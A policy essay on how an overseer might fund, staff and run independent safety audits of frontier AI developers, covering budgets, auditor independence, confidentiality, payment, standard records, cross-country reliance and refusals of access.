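To get a single working budget, suppose that a limited level 1 audit costs $300,000 and a full-scope one $600,000. The regular audits then cost $7.6 million. If an hour of an auditor's time costs $400, including computing and overheads, a level 2 audit takes 2,500 hours (four people for nearly four months), a full-scope level 1 audit 1,500, and a limited one 750. The extra reviews and unannounced checks add $960,000, bringing the total to about $8.6 million.

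If the overseer's budget is halved, it can either spread the remaining money thinly or concentrate it.

| | Full budget | Half, spread thinly | Half, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $8.56 million | $4.08 million | $4.28 million |
| Level 2 audits, all full-scope | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Level 1 audits, full-scope | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 1 audits, limited | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| **Coverage rate** | **100%** | **100%** | **67%** |
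| Developers with a full-scope audit | 67% | 0% | 17% |
| Risk areas examined, out of 48 | 40 | 24 | 20 |
| Risk areas examined at level 2 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Total hours on regular audits | 19,000 | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Median hours per regular audit | 1,500 | 750 | 750 |
| Extra reviews | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Unannounced checks | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Under the thin plan, the overseer could still announce that it had audited every developer, but anyone who looked at the full-scope audits or the level 2 results would see the cut. The median hours are the same under both plans, so the overseer should also publish hours for each type of audit. It should also report how many events qualified for an extra review. If 20 qualified, the share it reviewed would fall from 40% to 20%.

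Under the concentrated plan, two of the four leading developers have a level 2 audit each year and the other two have a limited one, with the pairs swapping every year. Each of the remaining eight developers has a limited audit every second year. This is probably the better plan, although it would look less impressive to the public. Level 1 auditors largely take a company's statements on trust, so under the thin plan nobody would check those statements thoroughly at any of the twelve developers.

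### Who should do the work?

The full programme takes 21,400 hours a year, about twelve people's full-time work. But those twelve would need to include specialists in biology, hacking, information security and corporate governance, and few organisations employ all of these. The table compares three groups that could supply them.

| | Skills | Independence | Access to secrets | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
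| Government inspectors | Hard to recruit at public salaries | No commercial ties, but open to political pressure | Can have legal powers and security clearances | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers |
| Licensed private auditors | Can pay more and hire subcontractors | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Set by law or contract; may see several rivals' secrets | Developers, or a common fund |
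| Evaluators inside the company | Learn its systems well | May grow close to its staff and fear losing access | Potentially the widest | Donors or the developer |

The usual objection to government inspectors is that the state cannot compete for AI specialists. Brundage suggests a partial answer in *The Launch of AVERI*, a post about the non-profit he co-founded to promote audits of frontier developers. A body outside the civil service could pay better than the government while remaining accountable to it. The government could also keep a small team of its own for work that requires legal powers, such as unannounced checks.

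Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners.

Private auditors can lose their independence through other business with the same client. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that several AI evaluators have signed an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the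 companies they assess. Accenture would not meet this condition because it runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its work there looks much like a contractor's. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but it might still sell itself to OpenAI one day, which gives it a reason to please OpenAI.

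A strict ban on other business would shrink an already small pool of auditors. The overseer could apply the ban only to lead auditors, who sign the conclusions, and let specialist subcontractors disclose their ties instead. It could also assign auditors at random from those without a conflict of interest, at least for level 1 audits, where a small team can do the work.

Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period. Each new team would need time to learn the company's systems. If that takes 300 hours, changing the team at all four leading developers every year would use 1,200 hours, nearly half of one level 2 audit. Changing teams every four years would use an average of 300 hours a year, so a long period between changes seems the better compromise.

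Evaluators embedded in a company may have wide access but little freedom to publish. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to NDTV. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier have more access and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to the middle tier's. An overseer should accept only audits whose evaluators have at least the middle tier's publication rights, since otherwise a developer could suppress a bad report.

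Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing what it learns in employee interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to statements from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Requiring confirmation or independent evidence protects readers from one engineer's mistaken remark, but employees also need a way to talk to auditors without their employer's knowledge. One of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October wrote that former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

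### Keeping the developers' secrets

Developers can reasonably object that every auditor gives thieves another target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

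Auditors can reduce this risk by limiting how many people know each secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Clubic reports that the METR team inside Anthropic is also separated from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic still withholds its models' architecture, because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

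Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors use computers supplied by the developer or work on its premises. They also want secure test environments that hide the auditor's tests from the developer, which could otherwise train its models to pass them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that customers do not use. For now, auditors at the four leading developers will probably have to do their most sensitive work on site.

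### Who should pay?

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the assessors so that no assessor depends on the company it examines. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion each. A single company's contribution could therefore pay for the whole twelve-developer programme. If all twelve contributed at that rate, their combined capital spending would need to be only about $17 billion to cover it.

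A developer that cannot choose its auditor or withhold the fee has much less influence over the result, even though the money still comes from developers. A voluntary fund would not fully solve the problem of influence, because a large contributor could stop paying after a bad report. A compulsory levy would, but it requires legislation.

The alternatives have drawbacks too. METR is funded by donations, so it doesn't need to charge developers, but Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the whole field. Public funding would free auditors from depending on the industry's money, but legislators could cut it if companies lobbied against it or public interest faded.

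A mix of all three kinds of examiner seems best. Licensed private auditors, paid from a levy, would do the twelve regular audits. Evaluators inside the four leading companies would watch for changes between audits and alert the overseer to any that needed a review. Government inspectors would do the unannounced checks and deal with companies that refuse access. With so many people involved, each might assume that somebody else is covering a risk. Brundage and colleagues propose making a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, including the subcontractors' work. The lead should therefore have to sign off on every area on the published list.

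### Making the audits comparable

Mother Jones complains that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor, including very different amounts of time and access. Some variation makes sense when assessors study different problems, but an overseer cannot compare audits if each developer negotiates its own rules.

In the twelve-developer programme, all auditors would work under the same contract and cover the same minimum areas. The contract would also limit how long a developer can delay publication of the findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, but without a deadline a developer could postpone an embarrassing report until after a product launch. A sensible start would be to allow a delay of up to 60 days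 for security weaknesses and no delay for other findings.

Each auditor would also fill in the same record, with these entries:

- the dates of the evidence gathering, and the hours worked on and off site
- the models and versions tested, with the tools and computing used
- each request for access, with the date and the result
- who chose the employees for interview, and whether a company representative attended
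- who paid, and any other business between auditor and developer
- every redaction, and whether it affected a conclusion

METR's updated review of Anthropic's February risk report lists the non-public evidence METR used, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. If every auditor published such a list, readers could see which conclusions rested on similar evidence.

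Auditors could still fill in the record carelessly or dishonestly, so someone has to check their work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms. The new body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose several grades of accreditation, with endorsements for specialities.

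Each year, this body could pick three of the twelve developers' audits at random, read the complete files and repeat a fifth of the tests. At 250 hours per audit, this would add $300,000 to the programme's cost. The body could then publish its opinion of each auditor by name.

The threat to withdraw accreditation may be weak while there are so few auditors. If four firms share the work equally and one loses its accreditation, a quarter of the audits may not happen. Graded accreditation would allow a milder penalty, such as barring a firm from level 2 audits for a year.

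The people who check auditors can have conflicts of interest too. AVERI hopes to do some of this checking informally. Brundage says that its donors include current and former staff of frontier developers, and that several developers have offered it free use of their models. No single donor provides most of its funding. A permanent oversight body should probably have stricter rules.

### Do templates turn audits into box-ticking?

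Developers can learn what a fixed template requires and prepare exactly that. If the template requires a procedure for stopping a release, the company can meet that requirement by producing a document. An auditor with more freedom might ask when somebody last used the procedure and what happened to that person. Templates also become outdated as new risks appear.

Brundage shares this worry, and warns against auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet deadlines and make a profit. He regards AEF-1, the voluntary standard his colleagues at AVERI helped write, as only a "bronze standard", and wants a more detailed and ambitious one. More detail would make audits easier to compare, but it could also give auditors more items to check off mechanically.

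The oversight body can avoid much of this problem by standardising the areas and the records but not the methods. It could also set aside 1,000 of the 2,500 hours in each level 2 audit for whatever the auditors find most worrying. These free hours would make the audits less alike, so auditors should report those findings separately from the results of the common part. When the oversight body rereads a file, it should check that the auditors used the free hours to follow up on leads rather than to polish their answers to the template.

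If audits were purely free-form, developers would press for whatever scope suited them, and nobody could tell whether a good report reflected a careful company or a lenient auditor. Audits should therefore include a short compulsory core, even if it leads to some box-ticking.

### Relying on another jurisdiction's audit

Developers sell their products in many countries, so their safety staff could spend much of the year answering the same questions from different auditors. Regulators can save time by relying on each other's work. Drug regulators in the United States and the European Union already rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, after assessing the competence of each other's inspectors.

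Double counting is easy to avoid if each audit has one identification number and one responsible body. Suppose countries X and Y have the same twelve developers on their registers. X audits six and Y audits five, including two that X also audits.

| | Own audits | Audits relied on | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Country Y | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| **Both together** | **11** | **–** | **9 of 12 (75%)** |

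Each country can truthfully report coverage of nine developers if it lists its own audits separately from those it relies on. Adding the two totals would count some developers twice and give 18, when there are only 12. Only the country that carried out an audit should count the hours spent on it.

Jurisdictions should also decide area by area whether to rely on each other's audits. An Illinois audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, so it cannot replace an evaluation in which the EU's AI Office tests the model itself. But a check of how well a company guards its model weights could serve both jurisdictions, if the weights are in the same place and the conclusion is still valid. A country should rely on an audit of a product only if the version sold there has the same safeguards as the audited version.

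A country that relies on a foreign audit needs to see the evidence, but Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some information. A regulator that can read only the public summary should say so and give the result a lower assurance level in its own table.

Relying on other countries' audits also means that one team's mistake can mislead several governments, and developers may favour whichever country has the most lenient auditors. Each year, every country should therefore repeat part of at least one audit it relied on. If the results differ for no good reason, it should stop relying on that auditor until the two bodies agree on the cause.

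### When a developer refuses access

Suppose Developer 11 lets auditors test its models but refuses to show them its incident log because the log contains customers' names. The auditors ask for a copy without the names. If the company provides one, they record that it granted the request in part. If it refuses again, they record the request, the date, the company's reason and what they could not check as a result.

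An independent mediator should then decide quickly whether the reason is good enough. If it is not, the auditors should count the refusal against the company. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, and the AI auditors could likewise state that they found no adequate support for Developer 11's claim to handle incidents well. They should not conclude that the log contains evidence of a disaster, since companies also withhold documents out of caution or on bad legal advice.

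Even a justified refusal leaves a gap in the audit. If privacy law forbids the company to share its incident log in any form, the auditors should not hold the refusal against the company, but they still cannot say how it handles incidents. Some exclusions, such as correspondence with lawyers, could apply to every developer. The overseer can publish these once and record only refusals that go beyond them.

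The grid of risk areas needs a separate mark for refusals, such as an R. With only a dash, readers might think the overseer chose not to examine that area.

Developer 12 refuses the whole audit. It stays on the register, so the coverage rate is 11 out of 12, or 92%. The overseer can spend some of the $300,000 it has saved on testing the developer's public models without the developer's help. The overseer should report this work as an evaluation, not as an audit.

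In a voluntary programme, the overseer can do little more than publish the refusal, and it should keep the R beside Developer 12's name until auditors have had access to the company. Other organisations could make refusing expensive. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits from developers that seek public contracts. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge less to companies with credible assessments, though they admit that the risks of AI are hard to insure because one failure could affect many customers at once.
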